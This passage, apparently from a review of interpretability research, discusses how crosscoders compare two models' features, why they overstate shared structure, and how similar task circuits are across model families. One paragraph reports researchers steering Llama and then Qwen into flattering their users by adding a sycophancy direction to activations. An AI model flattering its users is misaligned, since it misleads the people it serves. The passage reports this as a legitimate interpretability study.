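Jiralerspong and Bricken explain in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) that crosscoders favour shared features, because a feature that helps to reconstruct both models' activations reduces the training error more than one that helps with only one model. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) likewise suggests that standard crosscoders overestimate shared structure when two models' activations differ substantially. A high proportion of shared features is therefore weak evidence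 that two models are similar, unless researchers correct for this bias.

Jiralerspong and Bricken reserve some features for each model alone. In artificial data with known answers, this found more of the features specific to one model but usually produced more false positives. When they compared Llama with Qwen, a Chinese model, they found a feature in Qwen that controlled censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party, and one in Llama for claims of American superiority. Changing these features changed the models' answers as expected.

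The same crosscoder also provides evidence that the two models share structure. Jiralerspong and Bricken took a direction that makes Llama flatter its user, translated it through the shared features, and added the result to Qwen's activations, which made Qwen flatter in a very similar way. They had found the original direction without the crosscoder, so the transfer's success was not simply a product of the crosscoder's training.

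Apparent differences also need a baseline, because a crosscoder can produce seemingly specific features even when there is no systematic difference. *ChronoLens* (2026), a study of language change, therefore compares its crosscoders with "null" ones.

### Circuits for the same task

The evidence from circuits is also mixed. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits for modular arithmetic (as on a clock face) are 52 to 82 per cent similar in structure across three families of transformers. It cautions that calling such patterns universal would require much broader evidence.

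The figures are also hard to judge without knowing how similar unrelated circuits are. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds that, within one model, circuits made of whole components are largely the same for different tasks. Circuits made of individual neurons are more specific to a task but vary more between examples.

A model may not have a single circuit for a task that can be compared with another model's. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), circuits found on one version of a task often failed to explain the same model's behaviour on another version. Two models could therefore seem to differ only because researchers tested them on different examples.

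*What, Where, and How* (2026) compares two code models on two programming languages. The concepts that had circuits were consistent between the models, but the circuits appeared in different layers and built up differently. This fits the evidence from shared dictionaries, where descriptions carried over better than effects. But two models are too few to establish whether the differences came from architecture, training data or starting weights.
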